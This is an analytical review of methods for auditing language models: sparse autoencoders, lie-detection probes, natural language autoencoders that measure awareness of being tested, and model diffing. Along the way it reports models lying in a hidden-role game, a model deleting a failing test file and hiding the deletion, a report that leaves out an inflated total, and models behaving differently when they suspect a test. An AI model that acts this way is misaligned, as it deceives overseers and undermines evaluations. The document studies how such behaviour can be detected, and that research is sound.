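Auditors can use a sparse autoencoder to check whether features labeled as related to deception activate when a model lies. DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Secret Agenda*, using a game adapted from Secret Hitler in which players try to identify a hidden leader. They gave each model an invented record of earlier rounds, told it it was the leader, and had the other players ask which side it was on. A truthful answer would probably lose the game. All 38 models lied at least once. Some models played only a few times, so the study can't show how often any of them lies.

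In Google's Gemma 2, features labeled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" stayed inactive during most of the lies. Only one of the expected features, labeled as secrecy in interactions, was reliably active. DeLeeuw and colleagues also steered Llama 3.3 70B using more than 100 features with deception-related labels. Even when they turned these down as far as possible, the model kept lying about its team. When they turned down a feature labeled as about bananas, the model stopped mentioning bananas, so the steering tool worked for some subjects.

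The labels may be wrong. Each label is based on the texts that most activate its feature, and for these features those texts were presumably about deception. A feature that activates on stories of betrayal won't necessarily activate when a model falsely writes "I am a Snail". Alternatively, the autoencoder may have learned no feature for lying, perhaps because lying was rare in its training data.

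*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) compared probes trained on the activations of Gemma 2 27B with the same probes trained on sparse autoencoder features computed from those activations. The average AUROCs were within 0.04 of each other on four sets of lies, but many of these averages were near chance, and two methods that both fail will get similar scores. Probes trained and tested on the same set of lies give a more informative comparison. On one set they reached an AUROC of 0.92 with either activations or features, and on the other three sets the two results differed by at most 0.03.

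In this model, the dictionary kept nearly all the information the probes could use. That makes it less likely that the features lacked the signal and more likely that they were badly labelled, although the signal might also be spread over many features, none of which stands for lying. The evidence is indirect, because Moustafa and colleagues used different lies. To settle the question for the game, researchers could collect true and false answers to the same question and train a classifier on all the features. If the classifier worked, they could check the labels of the features it relied on. If it failed but a probe on the raw activations worked, the dictionary would have lost the information.

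A deception feature may also have had nothing to detect, because players of this game expect each other to bluff and the model may have represented its answer as a legitimate move.

DeLeeuw and colleagues report better results when they ignored the features' labels. They wrote 149 prompts that invite a model to trade on inside information, and found different overall patterns of features depending on whether the model made the trade or refused. But making an illegal trade is not in itself lying, and the features that differed most had labels such as "Securities market regulation" and "Trade execution code patterns". The patterns may therefore reflect the subject of the text rather than dishonesty.

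### Lies that the transcript cannot reveal

Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues (2025) created *Liars' Bench* to test detectors on lies that differ in the model's reason for lying and in what the lie is about. Detectors that worked on one kind of lie often failed on another, especially when nobody could recognize the lie from the transcript alone. Moustafa and colleagues tested several types of probe on four of its settings, using new training data. The table shows AUROCs for Mistral Small 3.1. The first column of results is for a probe trained on other lies, and the second is for a probe trained on half of the same set and tested on the other half.

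| What the model lies about | Trained on other lies | Trained on the same set |
|---|---|---|
| Its own identity, such as whether it is human | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| The answer to a hazardous multiple-choice question | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Whether it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.13 | 0.95 |

In the last setting, the first probe tended to score honest answers as more deceptive than lies. *Liars' Bench* had already reported an AUROC of 0.12 for Llama 3.3 70B there, so the reversal occurs in more than one model. The probe may be responding to harmful content, since an honest model admits that it knows how to do something dangerous, while a lying one gives a harmless-sounding denial. A probe trained on the same set did far better, but it could have used any difference between the two groups of answers. It also read the activations at a different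 point, after a follow-up question.

Moustafa and colleagues trained separate probes on three types of lie: fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. The best type to train on depended on the test set and the layer the probe read, and mixing all three never gave the best result.

Some of the labels may be wrong too. When Cooney and colleagues used a model to check the answer key for the multiple-choice setting, the results conflicted with 34 percent of the labels on Llama's supposed lies and 13 percent of those on its honest answers. If the key is wrong, a model that answers correctly would count as lying.

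These lies are hard for judges for a different reason. An honest model would also write that it doesn't know the user's gender, so a judge can identify the lie only if the model's reasoning reveals it or the judge has learned the secret elsewhere. For ordinary facts, a judge can use its own knowledge to estimate what the other model knows, an advantage described in EleutherAI's *Aletheia Retrospective*, an account of a lie-detection contest. A judge can also consider the context. Each of the five linear probes in EleutherAI's tests tended to score honest answers as more deceptive than lies on at least one unfamiliar dataset.

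A language model trained to detect lies can still do much worse on types of lie that weren't in its training data. Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to answer whether they had lied. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie in the training data, but stayed between 0.70 and 0.75 on new types. A detector trained on models denying one ability worked well when models denied another, but not on factual lies. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, reached 0.98 to 0.99 with prompting alone, though some of the transcripts included an explicit instruction to lie, which may have made those lies easier to detect.

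### The lack of confirmed examples

Almost all of these lies come from situations researchers set up to produce them. Smith and colleagues argue that nobody has the examples needed to test a detector of strategic deception, because calling a case strategic requires a claim about what the model believes and wants. They found that several existing tests don't support such a claim.

In one MASK prompt, the model is a secret service agent who must tell the president whether a facility is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied, but it also described the agent's rigid posture and unblinking gaze, as if it were writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would likely write prompts like MASK's, it often named an AI safety researcher. A detector that didn't flag such an answer as deceptive might be correct, but the benchmark would count it as a miss.

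*Liars' Bench* looks only for statements that the model believes to be false, without trying to measure intent. This makes examples easier to find, but a prompt can change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to make Gemini drop that identity. With the MASK prompts, telling Gemini to stop role-playing almost always worked. Gemini may therefore have been sincere when it said it was Qwen.

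Researchers can also take their labels from the model's written reasoning, where the model sometimes states that it intends to deceive. Smith and colleagues accept this method for current models. But these labels cover only lies that a judge could find by reading the reasoning, so researchers can't use them to test whether a detector would find a lie that the model never mentions there.

Cooney and colleagues also tested whether a hidden belief affected other behavior. For example, they asked the models with a gender secret to translate sentences into French, where the grammar can depend on whether the speaker is a man or a woman. On a range of such questions, the newer of their two base models gave answers matching the trained gender 78 percent of the time. This is better evidence of a belief than a denial alone, although the researchers had trained that belief into the model.

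Smith and colleagues don't rule out that a detector developed on simple lies might work on strategic ones. They argue that nobody can currently confirm it, so nobody could justify an expensive decision, such as halting a deployment, on the detector's output alone. Detectors also transfer poorly between the types of lie that researchers can already produce, which is a further reason for doubt.

The objection matters less when an auditor only wants help finding misconduct. Cooney and colleagues distinguish this aim from the stronger one of making confident claims about a model's beliefs, which they consider out of reach for current methods. To find misconduct, auditors can calibrate a detector on reports that contradict an agent's logs, without settling what the agent believed. Smith and colleagues see agents as a promising source of clearer cases, because an agent's actions can conflict with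 its words. The detection rate on such cases would not apply to an agent that made its actions match a false story.

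## Awareness of being tested: what Claude said against what its activations showed

A behavioral test is weaker evidence about a model if the model recognizes the test, as Gemini seems to have done with the MASK prompts. Suppose a model misbehaves in a tenth of the situations it thinks are real, and never when it suspects a test. If it recognizes none of an auditor's 100 scenarios, it has about a 1 in 38,000 chance of behaving well in all of them, so a clean result would be strong evidence that the auditor is not dealing with such a model. If it recognizes all 100, it is certain to behave well in them, so the auditor learns nothing from a clean result.

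The simplest way to detect this awareness is to search the model's replies and written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but this misses cases where a model acts on its awareness without mentioning it. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained coding models to use type hints (optional labels in Python code) more often when a task looked like a test. They then resampled one model's reasoning until they could detect no mention of testing in it. A gap of 7.0 percent in type-hint use remained between test and non-test contexts, and in a smaller replication with another model the gap was 65.3 percent.

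Those researchers had trained their models to treat tests differently, so they knew that the models did. Anthropic has no such prior knowledge about its Claude models. It has compared what the models say about being tested with descriptions of their activations produced by natural language autoencoders.

### How an NLA learns to describe activations

Both halves of an NLA start as copies of the model under study. The describer turns an activation h into a description z, and the rebuilder turns z back into an activation R(z). Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train the pair to minimize the reconstruction loss:

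loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

The error is the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one, averaged over many activations. The rebuilder learns by ordinary regression. The describer writes several descriptions of each activation, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to write the ones that led to a smaller error.

The researchers report quality as the fraction of variance explained:

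FVE = 1 − loss / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. A rebuilder that always output the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Their finished NLAs scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

A copy of the model with no extra training writes nonsense when given an activation as input, so the researchers gave both halves some preliminary training. They had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and list what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The describer learned to produce these lists from activations, which brought the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4 before the main training began. An NLA therefore starts by imitating Opus 4.5's guesses about what another model is "thinking about", which the researchers acknowledge introduces unknown biases.

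The loss also does little to discourage invented details, because it penalizes a false claim only if the claim makes the activation harder to rebuild. When the researchers deleted claims from descriptions one at a time, deleting true claims hurt the reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify which claims were false. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training. Repetition was a better guide, since claims that recurred at several neighboring positions in the text were more often true.

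All of these results concern claims about the input text, which anyone can check, unlike claims that the model suspects a test.

### Checks that don't need ground truth

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead changed things that should make a model more or less suspicious and looked for matching changes in the NLA's descriptions. They took 50 random tokens from each Claude Opus 4.6 transcript and counted the transcript as showing awareness if a judge found a reference to testing in any of the 50 descriptions. The judge agreed with two of the researchers on 97 percent of the 186 descriptions they labeled by hand.

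In 10 of 16 evaluations, the NLA flagged more than 5 percent of transcripts as showing awareness of being tested, and in seven of those ten the model never said that it was being tested. The NLA flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from real coding sessions. When the researchers steered the model toward or away from the idea of being tested, the share of flagged transcripts rose or fell accordingly in all six evaluations they tried. When they rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to sound more realistic, the share fell or stayed the same in every one, though several of the differences could have been noise.

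These checks show that the descriptions respond to the right things, but not that they track a belief, because each change also altered how much the text or the activations resembled a test. Some of the descriptions that counted as aware only named a format, such as "Consistent with swebench task format". A model can register that a question looks like an exam question, just as it registers that a question is in French, without drawing any conclusion about why someone is asking it. Both flagged coding sessions, for example, were conversations about designing evaluations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the readings only to compare evaluations or conditions, because a reading of 20 percent doesn't mean the model believes it is being tested 20 percent of the time.

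### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which the company released to a limited set of partners in April, compares stated and unstated awareness of being tested across many transcripts. The transcripts came from Anthropic's automated behavioral audit, in which an AI investigator puts the model into invented scenarios and tries to draw out bad behavior. A judge first removed transcripts whose scenario or system prompt mentioned evaluation or monitoring.

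A judge checked whether the model's reply or reasoning in each turn mentioned being in an evaluation. Anthropic also ran the describer on one activation per turn and graded the description for signs of awareness. Anthropic used the activation at the colon after "Assistant", which marks the start of the turn, because models often store information there about the upcoming reply.

Anthropic found no stated or internal awareness of being tested in 83.0 percent of turns, ambiguous signs in 9.4 percent, and awareness in 7.6 percent. A chart in the card divides the 7.6 percent further, and *Evaluation Awareness*, a page of notes on the card, reports internal awareness only in 6.5 percent of all turns, stated awareness only in 0.8 percent, and both in 0.3 percent. The table leaves out the ambiguous turns.

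| Percent of all turns | Model said it was being tested | Model didn't say so | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLA description shows awareness | 0.3 | 6.5 | 6.8 |
| NLA description doesn't | 0.8 | 83.0 | 83.8 |
| Total | 1.1 | 89.5 | 90.6 |

The two methods agree on 83.3 of the 90.6 points, so their raw agreement is 92 percent. By chance, both would be negative on 0.925 × 0.988 of the turns and both positive on 0.075 × 0.012, which sums to 0.9146. Cohen's kappa is then

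κ = (0.9194 − 0.9146) / (1 − 0.9146) ≈ 0.06

so the methods agree barely more than chance would produce.

This kappa could not have been high, because the NLA flagged six times as many turns as the model's own statements did. Even if the NLA had caught every stated case, kappa would have been only 0.26 with 6.8 percent of turns flagged. The difference in rates is expected, since NLAs are used to find awareness that the model doesn't mention. It is more worrying that the NLA flagged only 27 percent of the turns in which the model said it was being tested, where awareness is least in doubt. It flagged 7 percent of the other turns, so the two measurements are still related.

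This makes it hard to know how much unstated awareness there was. If the NLA missed unstated awareness just as often and raised no false alarms, about 25 percent of turns would involve awareness, rather than 7.6 percent. Nothing in the card establishes either condition, and false alarms would lower the estimate.

### Why the NLA missed most of the stated cases

The ambiguous turns might account for some of the misses. Anthropic doesn't explain how it classified turns in which the model mentioned a test but the description was unclear. If such turns are in the ambiguous group, the model mentioned tests in more than 1.1 percent of turns. If they are in the "stated only" group, some of the misses were borderline. However the ambiguous turns are classified, though, agreement is unlikely to be high. If the model mentioned a test in none of them, kappa is 0.01 when they all count as aware readings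 and 0.06 when none do.

The position of the activation is a more promising explanation. The describer read each turn before the model had written any of it, so it could not detect a suspicion that arose partway through the model's reasoning. But position did not fully explain a similar failure in Claude Opus 4.6. In a test of whether that model would resort to blackmail, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found less awareness in the NLA's descriptions than in the model's own statements, partly because they sampled only 50 tokens from responses of several thousand. Yet even the descriptions of tokens right next to a statement about being tested didn't mention testing. To separate the two explanations for Mythos Preview, Anthropic could run the describer on activations from just before, during and after each such statement.

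### Rates that depend on the unit

The 6.5 percent figure is a share of turns. Anthropic also found unstated awareness in 28.7 percent of conversations and in a majority of investigations. Each investigation contains several conversations because the investigator can restart a scenario. Some of the investigations with unstated awareness ended with a debriefing that openly discussed evaluation, which inflates the share of investigations.

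As a control, Anthropic examined about 2,700 turns from real coding sessions inside the company. The NLA flagged seven of them (0.3 percent), and the model never mentioned a test. The readings in the audit are therefore not just background noise. However, most coding sessions are uneventful, and Anthropic warns that false alarms could be more common in higher-stakes real conversations.

Anthropic also built a linear probe from prompts that described the situation as a test and prompts that didn't. The probe was noisy and only weakly correlated with the NLA's readings. The card presents four conversations that both methods flagged. In one, a customer of a fictional credit union asks about adding a beneficiary and hints at suicidal thoughts. The model offers crisis resources and reasons about the customer as a real person, while the NLA describes the exchange as an AI safety test. Agreement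 between the two methods makes these cases more credible, but Anthropic picked them for that agreement, so they are not typical of what the NLA flagged.

According to quotations in *Evaluation Awareness*, Anthropic thought a rate of about 29 percent of transcripts was low enough that, together with other evidence, it had "a reasonably comprehensive understanding" of the model's behavior in extreme cases. This is reasonable for a model like the one in the opening example, which would have only about a 1 in 1,800 chance of a clean result even if it recognized 29 of the 100 scenarios.

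But awareness was especially common in scenarios about being shut down, having great autonomy in high-stakes settings, or discovering unethical or dangerous information during a harmless task. Suppose that ten of the scenarios involve shutdown and the model recognizes eight as tests. It would then behave well in all ten 81 percent of the time, so the test would reveal very little about how it responds to a real shutdown. Anthropic saw no obvious difference between the model's alignment scores on the scenarios that aroused the most suspicion and its scores on the rest. This is mildly reassuring, although the scenarios also differ in other ways that affect the scores.

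### The deleted test file

In one training episode, two methods of reading activations gave conflicting results. Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to make five failing software tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke another test that had been passing. The model then deleted that test's file, reasoning that "removing a file is different" from modifying one. It reported that all five tests passed but did not mention the deletion.

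The model never wrote about being graded. The NLA's descriptions mentioned a grader at about 10 percent of tokens, with phrases such as "grading will check this" just after the deletion. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) also had active features for self-aware rule-breaking, but none for awareness of a grader. Anthropic was inclined to trust the NLA because its descriptions mentioned grading so often, and suspected that the SAE was too limited, perhaps too small to have learned the relevant feature.

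The repetition is weaker evidence than it looks. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues showed that repeated claims about the input text are more often true, and the input text here included a system prompt stating that most of the model's reward would come from making the failing tests pass. A describer that picked up this sentence could mention grading at many tokens even if the model wasn't considering a grader at those tokens. Anthropic could test this by removing the sentence, rerunning the task and checking whether the descriptions still mention grading.

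Researchers could also test its explanation for why the SAE showed nothing by running the SAE on texts that openly discuss graders. If some feature is reliably active on those texts but inactive during the deletion, the SAE learned the concept, and its size is not the problem. If they find no such feature, they could compare a probe trained on the original activations with one trained on all the SAE's features, as for the inactive deception features in Gemma 2. That would show whether the SAE had lost the information or the researchers had failed to recognize it.

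Anthropic later ran part of such a test on a version of Claude Mythos 5, as reported in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are one model with different safeguards. The researchers built probes by comparing prompts such as "The Assistant is writing code" with versions that added that a judge would grade the code. They then applied the probes to training episodes in which the model could exploit an AI grader. Probe scores were higher in the episodes that the NLA had flagged for grader awareness. The probes don't use a describer that could invent details, so their agreement with the NLA is good evidence that the NLA was detecting something in the activations.

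The SAEs again failed to measure grader awareness. This time Anthropic suggested that either the SAEs may lack the relevant features or its procedure for interpreting features may be inadequate, and the probe results are consistent with both explanations.

### Suppressing the awareness

Steering can test whether a model's representation of being tested affects its behavior. For an earlier version of Mythos Preview, Anthropic used pairs of contrasting prompts to build one vector for each of three contrasts: agents that do or don't recognize a test, outputs that are or aren't monitored, and agents that do or don't behave differently when observed. Anthropic suppressed each vector at every layer during the behavioral audit. As controls, it suppressed vectors built from irrelevant pairs, such as a train that "arrived at the station" and one that "left the station".

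Suppressing the awareness vectors made the model mention tests less often and misbehave moderately more. Cooperation with human misuse rose most, cooperation with harmful system prompts rose less, and power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. Average deception scores also rose slightly, but only because of marginal changes in the judge's ratings, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10. Even with its awareness suppressed, the model misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without steering.

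This suggests that some of the model's good behavior in the audit depended on something these directions represent, though that may not be awareness of a test. Anthropic later noted outside research, supported by its own experiments, suggesting that a similar vector also affects how conversational and friendly the model is. A friendlier model might help with a harmful request whether or not it suspects a test.

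The repeat on Mythos 5 gave weaker results. Anthropic used a tenth of the earlier steering strength on 200 scenarios, favoring those in which the model tends to mention tests. Only the vector for behaving differently when observed clearly both reduced stated awareness and increased misbehavior. The monitoring vector increased misbehavior without significantly reducing stated awareness, and the testing vector's effects were no larger than the controls'. Relative to the strongest awareness vector, the five control vectors had "comparable or smaller" effects on misbehavior. If some of these irrelevant vectors did have comparable effects, most of the increase in misbehavior could come from disturbing the model rather than from suppressing its awareness.

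In the transcripts with the largest changes, the model's reasoning often identified a concern about the request, but the model went ahead anyway or left the concern out of its final output. Anthropic suggests that awareness of testing may affect whether the model acts on a concern more than whether it notices one.

In coding tasks, steering against grader awareness changed how the model presented its solutions more than it changed their content. The model less often flagged minor decisions as judgment calls or announced that it had followed the instructions, and it earned less reward. Rewriting the training prompts to resemble real use also reduced these habits, but it lowered the NLA's measure of grader awareness only modestly, so other features of the prompts must also affect the habits.

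Fraser-Taliente and colleagues test an NLA description more directly, though only on a toy task. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number while its system prompt rewarded even ones. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took the NLA's description at one token of the prompt, replaced "reward" with "penalty", and had the rebuilder turn both versions back into activations. When they steered the model with the difference between the two, the model gave odd numbers much more often, and the edit worked better than a random vector. This is good evidence that the description captured something the model was using, but the behavior is fragile, and the experiment doesn't seem to replicate on the public version of the model.

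### Four measures of awareness in Claude Mythos 5

For Mythos 5, Anthropic sampled 300 tokens from the model's turns in each transcript, instead of the single token per turn it had used before, and applied both the NLA and three probes to them. It also added a question at the end of each transcript, asking the model how likely the conversation was to be an evaluation. The table shows what each method found when Anthropic compared its most realistic audit scenarios, which it based on real coding sessions, with actual sessions.

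| Method | Score for a transcript | Realistic scenarios compared with real sessions |
|---|---|---|
| NLA | Share of the 300 descriptions that show awareness | Markedly higher |
| Probes | Average of each probe's highest score, standardized | Similar |
| Follow-up question | Model's own estimate, from 0 to 1 | Markedly higher |

An auditor with only the probes might conclude that these scenarios look like real use to the model, while one with the NLA or the follow-up question would conclude that they don't. The follow-up question may overstate awareness, because asking can lead a model to notice clues it had overlooked. The NLA doesn't have that problem, so its agreement with the follow-up question is some reason to doubt the probes here.

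All three methods distinguished the audit as a whole from real use and gave higher scores to scenarios that another model had rated as more suspicious. Spontaneous remarks about testing were also more common in those scenarios. But across the audit transcripts, the correlations between the three methods were positive but small. Both results can hold because a method can detect the average difference between tests and real use without reliably showing which individual tests the model recognized. Anthropic suggests that the methods may capture different aspects of awareness, or that some of them are noisy or biased. Differences in scoring could also contribute to the small correlations, since a single suspicious sentence can give a transcript a high probe score while barely affecting the share of tokens that the NLA flags.

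The larger sample of tokens, though from a different model, suggests that position is probably not the whole explanation for the misses in Mythos Preview. Reading throughout that model's turns should have reduced this problem, but the NLA's scores were still only weakly correlated with how often the model spontaneously mentioned a test. However, Anthropic compared whole scenarios rather than turns.

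The methods agreed better about how grader awareness changed during training. Both the NLA and a monitor that read only the model's written reasoning showed it increasing in the high-risk coding tasks, though the monitor flagged far fewer episodes than the NLA did.

### What a model mentions and what it can tell when asked

Later cards measure unstated awareness less. The analysis of model internals in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, describes individual NLA findings but gives no rate. In one, the model noticed while auditing expenses that overlapping rules would count the same receipt twice. It wrote that it would note the overlap, but its final report gave the inflated total without mentioning the problem. The NLA's descriptions included "the grader likely won't care", although the prompt had not mentioned a grader.

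The same card includes testing by the UK AI Security Institute, which examined whether the model would sabotage AI safety research. Opus 5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.8 percent of runs in the main evaluation. When the institute showed it pairs of real transcripts and synthetic reproductions and asked which was which, it was right 95 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. The model may not have made this distinction unprompted during the test, but the low rate of spontaneous remarks doesn't show that it mistook the scenarios for real use. The institute concludes that it can't be confident that the model's good results represent its behavior in real use.

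Stated awareness has also changed unevenly from model to model. Anthropic reports that it was significantly higher in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models, and that the model's internal representations could largely distinguish evaluations from real use, with only modest effects on behavior so far. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described stated awareness as in line with previous models. Remarks about testing track the other measures only weakly, so a stable rate of such remarks doesn't show that awareness itself is stable.

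Awareness of being tested can make a model behave worse, although auditors usually worry that it will make a model look better than it is. One pattern that Anthropic found with an NLA in an early version of Mythos 5.1 is "Knowingly failing a refusal evaluation", in which the model seems to think that its environment is fake. The audit of Mythos 5.1 also included a new measure of how often a model takes a seriously harmful action after deciding that its situation isn't real. Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 did so significantly less than Mythos 5. Such failures in a test may make a model's ordinary behavior look worse than it is, but the same behavior is dangerous if the model mistakes a real situation for a test.

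## Differences between two models: LLM annotators against SAE features

An auditor can decide to look for bias, deception or awareness of being tested, but a developer who has just retrained a model also needs to know about changes that nobody thought to test for. Model diffing is meant to find such changes by automatically listing the ways in which two models' outputs differ. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of making this list, one based on LLM annotators and the other on sparse autoencoder (SAE) features.

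### The two pipelines

Both pipelines start from the same data. The researchers sent 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, to the two models and saved one reply per prompt from each.

In the LLM pipeline, Gemini 2.5 Flash reads each pair of replies and writes remarks about how they differ, such as "Model A is more verbose". The pipeline replaces the models' names with a placeholder so that remarks about verbosity are grouped together whichever model they describe. It then converts each remark into a vector that represents its meaning and groups similar vectors into clusters. Gemini summarizes each cluster as a single finding. The pipeline attributes the finding to the model that most of the cluster's remarks were about, and drops the cluster if fewer than 65 percent were about that model.

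The SAE pipeline comes from *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025). A separate "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, processes every prompt and reply, and an SAE decomposes the reader's activations into features. A feature counts as present if it is active anywhere in the reply. The pipeline computes how often each feature is present in each model's replies and selects the features whose frequencies differ most between the two models. Gemini 2.5 Flash relabels the selected features from examples and summarizes them as findings.

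The SAE's features describe how Llama represents the compared models' text, and the SAE never receives those models' own activations. Both methods therefore analyze the models' outputs, so both work on closed models. Researchers can also train a dictionary on the compared models' activations, but Barez and colleagues warn that this can falsely mark features as exclusive to one model.

### Frequency and accuracy

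Kempf and colleagues tested the findings on 500 new prompts, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. For each finding and each pair of replies, the judge chose the reply that fitted the finding better, or neither. It didn't know which model the finding was about, and the order of the replies was random. Each finding then received two scores:

frequency = prompts where the judge chose either reply / all prompts

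accuracy = prompts where it chose the model named in the finding / prompts where it chose either reply

A judge that picked replies at random would give an accuracy of about 50 percent.

Jiang and colleagues reported that their SAE pipeline found larger differences than LLM pipelines that cost two to eight times as much. They measured the size of a difference by how much more often a property appeared in one model's replies than in the other's. This measure combines how many prompts a finding applies to (frequency) with how often it is right about which model is which (accuracy), and roughly equals frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1). A finding that applies to 10 percent of prompts and is always right therefore scores 0.1, the same as one that applies to every prompt but is right only 55 percent of the time and is almost no help in telling the models apart. When Kempf and colleagues scored frequency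 and accuracy separately and used an improved LLM pipeline, the two methods performed about equally well overall.

Under its instructions, the judge could answer "neither" only after applying four tie-breakers, which pushed it to choose a side even when the difference was slight. Frequency therefore isn't quite the rate at which a behavior occurs.

### Findings that both methods made

The table shows pairs of similar findings from the three comparisons, with the accuracy and then the frequency in brackets.

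| Changed model | LLM annotators | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B trained on risky financial advice | Unethical, dangerous or harmful advice (100%, 3.4%) | Potentially harmful advice, often presented as a simple or overconfident solution (96.5%, 17.2%) |
| Preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Tables that organize information (96.5%, 11.4%) | More of the pipe and hyphen characters that make up tables (95.7%, 9.2%) |
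| Gemma 2 9B trained to assume a female user | Shorter replies (97.3%, 83.0%) | Shorter replies that end abruptly after a complete thought (96.3%, 32.7%) |
| The same Gemma model | Repetitive content (94.1%, 13.6%) | Repetitive or nonsensical text (88.6%, 7.0%) |

Both methods found that the Qwen model gave harmful advice. The annotators described the harm directly, while the SAE pipeline emphasized the model's overconfident style and also detected its tendency to recommend aggressive growth strategies. The annotators' perfect accuracy is based on only 17 of the 500 prompts, so the true accuracy could be as low as about 80 percent.

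Only the annotators reported that the Qwen model's replies had become much shorter. A direct count confirmed this, with the average falling from 495.8 tokens to 68.1. The SAE pipeline doesn't measure length directly, but length can distort its results. Suppose a feature has a 0.2 percent chance of being active at each token, whichever model wrote the text. It would appear in about 63 percent of 496-token replies and 13 percent of 68-token replies. The pipeline would then report a large difference in content even though only the length had changed.

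The Gemini comparison set the stable version of a commercial model against a preview of its successor. Both methods found that the preview used more tables, and a text search showed an increase from 0.7 to 13.9 percent of replies. If no prompt produced a table from both versions, the preview wrote 95 percent of the replies with tables, which is close to the accuracy calculated for both findings from the judge's verdicts. This is good evidence that the judge was reliable on a feature as visible as a table. The SAE pipeline also explicitly reported more mathematical notation, and a search confirmed that equations had increased from 5.2 to 11.1 percent of replies.

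### The assumption that both methods missed

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained the Gemma model to assume that its user was a woman. They used 500 first-person questions on subjects such as health and lifestyle, with answers that suited a female user. They also trained the model to deny knowing the user's gender.

Neither pipeline found this assumption. Both reported a general loss of quality, with shorter, less detailed replies that were sometimes repetitive or incomplete. These were real side effects of the fine-tuning. But an auditor who took the methods' agreement as a sign that the audit was thorough would have described a slightly worse model and missed the one behavior researchers had planted in it. The auditor could not have detected this omission from accuracy and frequency, which apply only to findings a method has already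 made.

Kempf and colleagues then investigated why both methods had failed. The fine-tuned model did assume a female user when asked questions like "What should I wear to a wedding?", so the training had worked. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate how likely each of the 1,000 WildChat prompts was to bring out the assumption, and only 57 scored 4 or 5 out of 5. For each of these, they collected 200 replies from the original model and 200 from the fine-tuned one. LLM judges found that both models assumed a female user in less than 7 percent of replies, with no significant difference between them. The result was similar for 513 prompts selected from a pool of nearly 20,000.

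The shortage of suitable prompts doesn't fully explain the miss. If the fine-tuned model had assumed a female user in every reply to those 57 prompts, the behavior would have appeared in 5.7 percent of the data, which is more than the 3.4 percent frequency of the annotators' harmful-advice finding. But if it made that assumption in only 7 percent of those replies, the behavior would appear in about four replies out of 1,000, and about as often in the original model's replies, so no method based only on these replies could have reliably found a difference.

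The rate may have been so low because the prompts did not resemble the training questions. One prompt asked for an article on staying safe in Morocco for the user's travel guide. The fine-tuned model seemed to assume the user was female in 30 percent of its replies to this prompt. One reply, for example, gave advice beginning "As a woman". But the article would address the guide's readers, so even these replies are doubtful evidence of what the model assumed about the user.

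The judges were also unreliable on this question. Two replies to a similar prompt recommended modest clothing, "especially for women". Gemini 2.5 Flash labeled one as assuming a female user and the other as neutral. It also disagreed with Gemini 3 Flash about which of the two models made the assumption more often on English prompts. Inconsistent labels make a real difference look smaller, so the judges may have missed a slight difference, though probably not a large one, given 11,400 replies from each model.

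Other methods have recovered the gender from models trained in this way, but the researchers specified what to look for. Cywiński and colleagues found that an LLM auditor guessed the user's gender correctly more than 90 percent of the time with the best techniques, which used only the model's text. They told the auditor that the secret was the user's gender, so chance accuracy was 50 percent. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, read the gender from activations. An agent that searches a database of activations and builds its own probes was right 94 percent of the time, and an activation oracle was right 91 percent of the time. An SAE was right 72 percent of the time, but only after the researchers removed every feature label that didn't explicitly concern gender. Without that step, it did no better than chance.

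These results show that the activations contained the information, and Kempf and colleagues think that access to the activations might have revealed the assumption. But a developer who doesn't suspect a gender assumption would have no reason to filter the labels for gender. Kempf and colleagues also suggest choosing prompts to suit the behavior of interest, but that too requires the developer to know what to look for. Including many personal questions about clothes, health, money and family could partly solve this problem, because the answers could reveal assumptions about users without anyone guessing them in advance.

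Stricter statistics would not have helped. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes a method that has an LLM propose differences from one set of replies, then checks them on another set with a significance test corrected for multiple comparisons. The test reduces false findings, but it can't check a difference that the LLM never proposed.

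### The same model as annotator and judge

Gemini 2.5 Flash listed the differences in the LLM pipeline, then summarized and judged the findings of both pipelines. As the judge, it confirmed a larger share of the LLM pipeline's findings than of the SAE pipeline's on the prompts that had produced them. Kempf and colleagues take this as a sign that the LLM pipeline is more robust. The gap could also arise because Gemini tends to confirm differences that it listed itself, while the SAE findings start from another model's features.

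*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) analyzed 13,760 judgments on medical tasks and again found that judges tend to favor their own model's writing. This bias probably gave neither pipeline an advantage here, because Gemini wrote the final wording of the findings in both.

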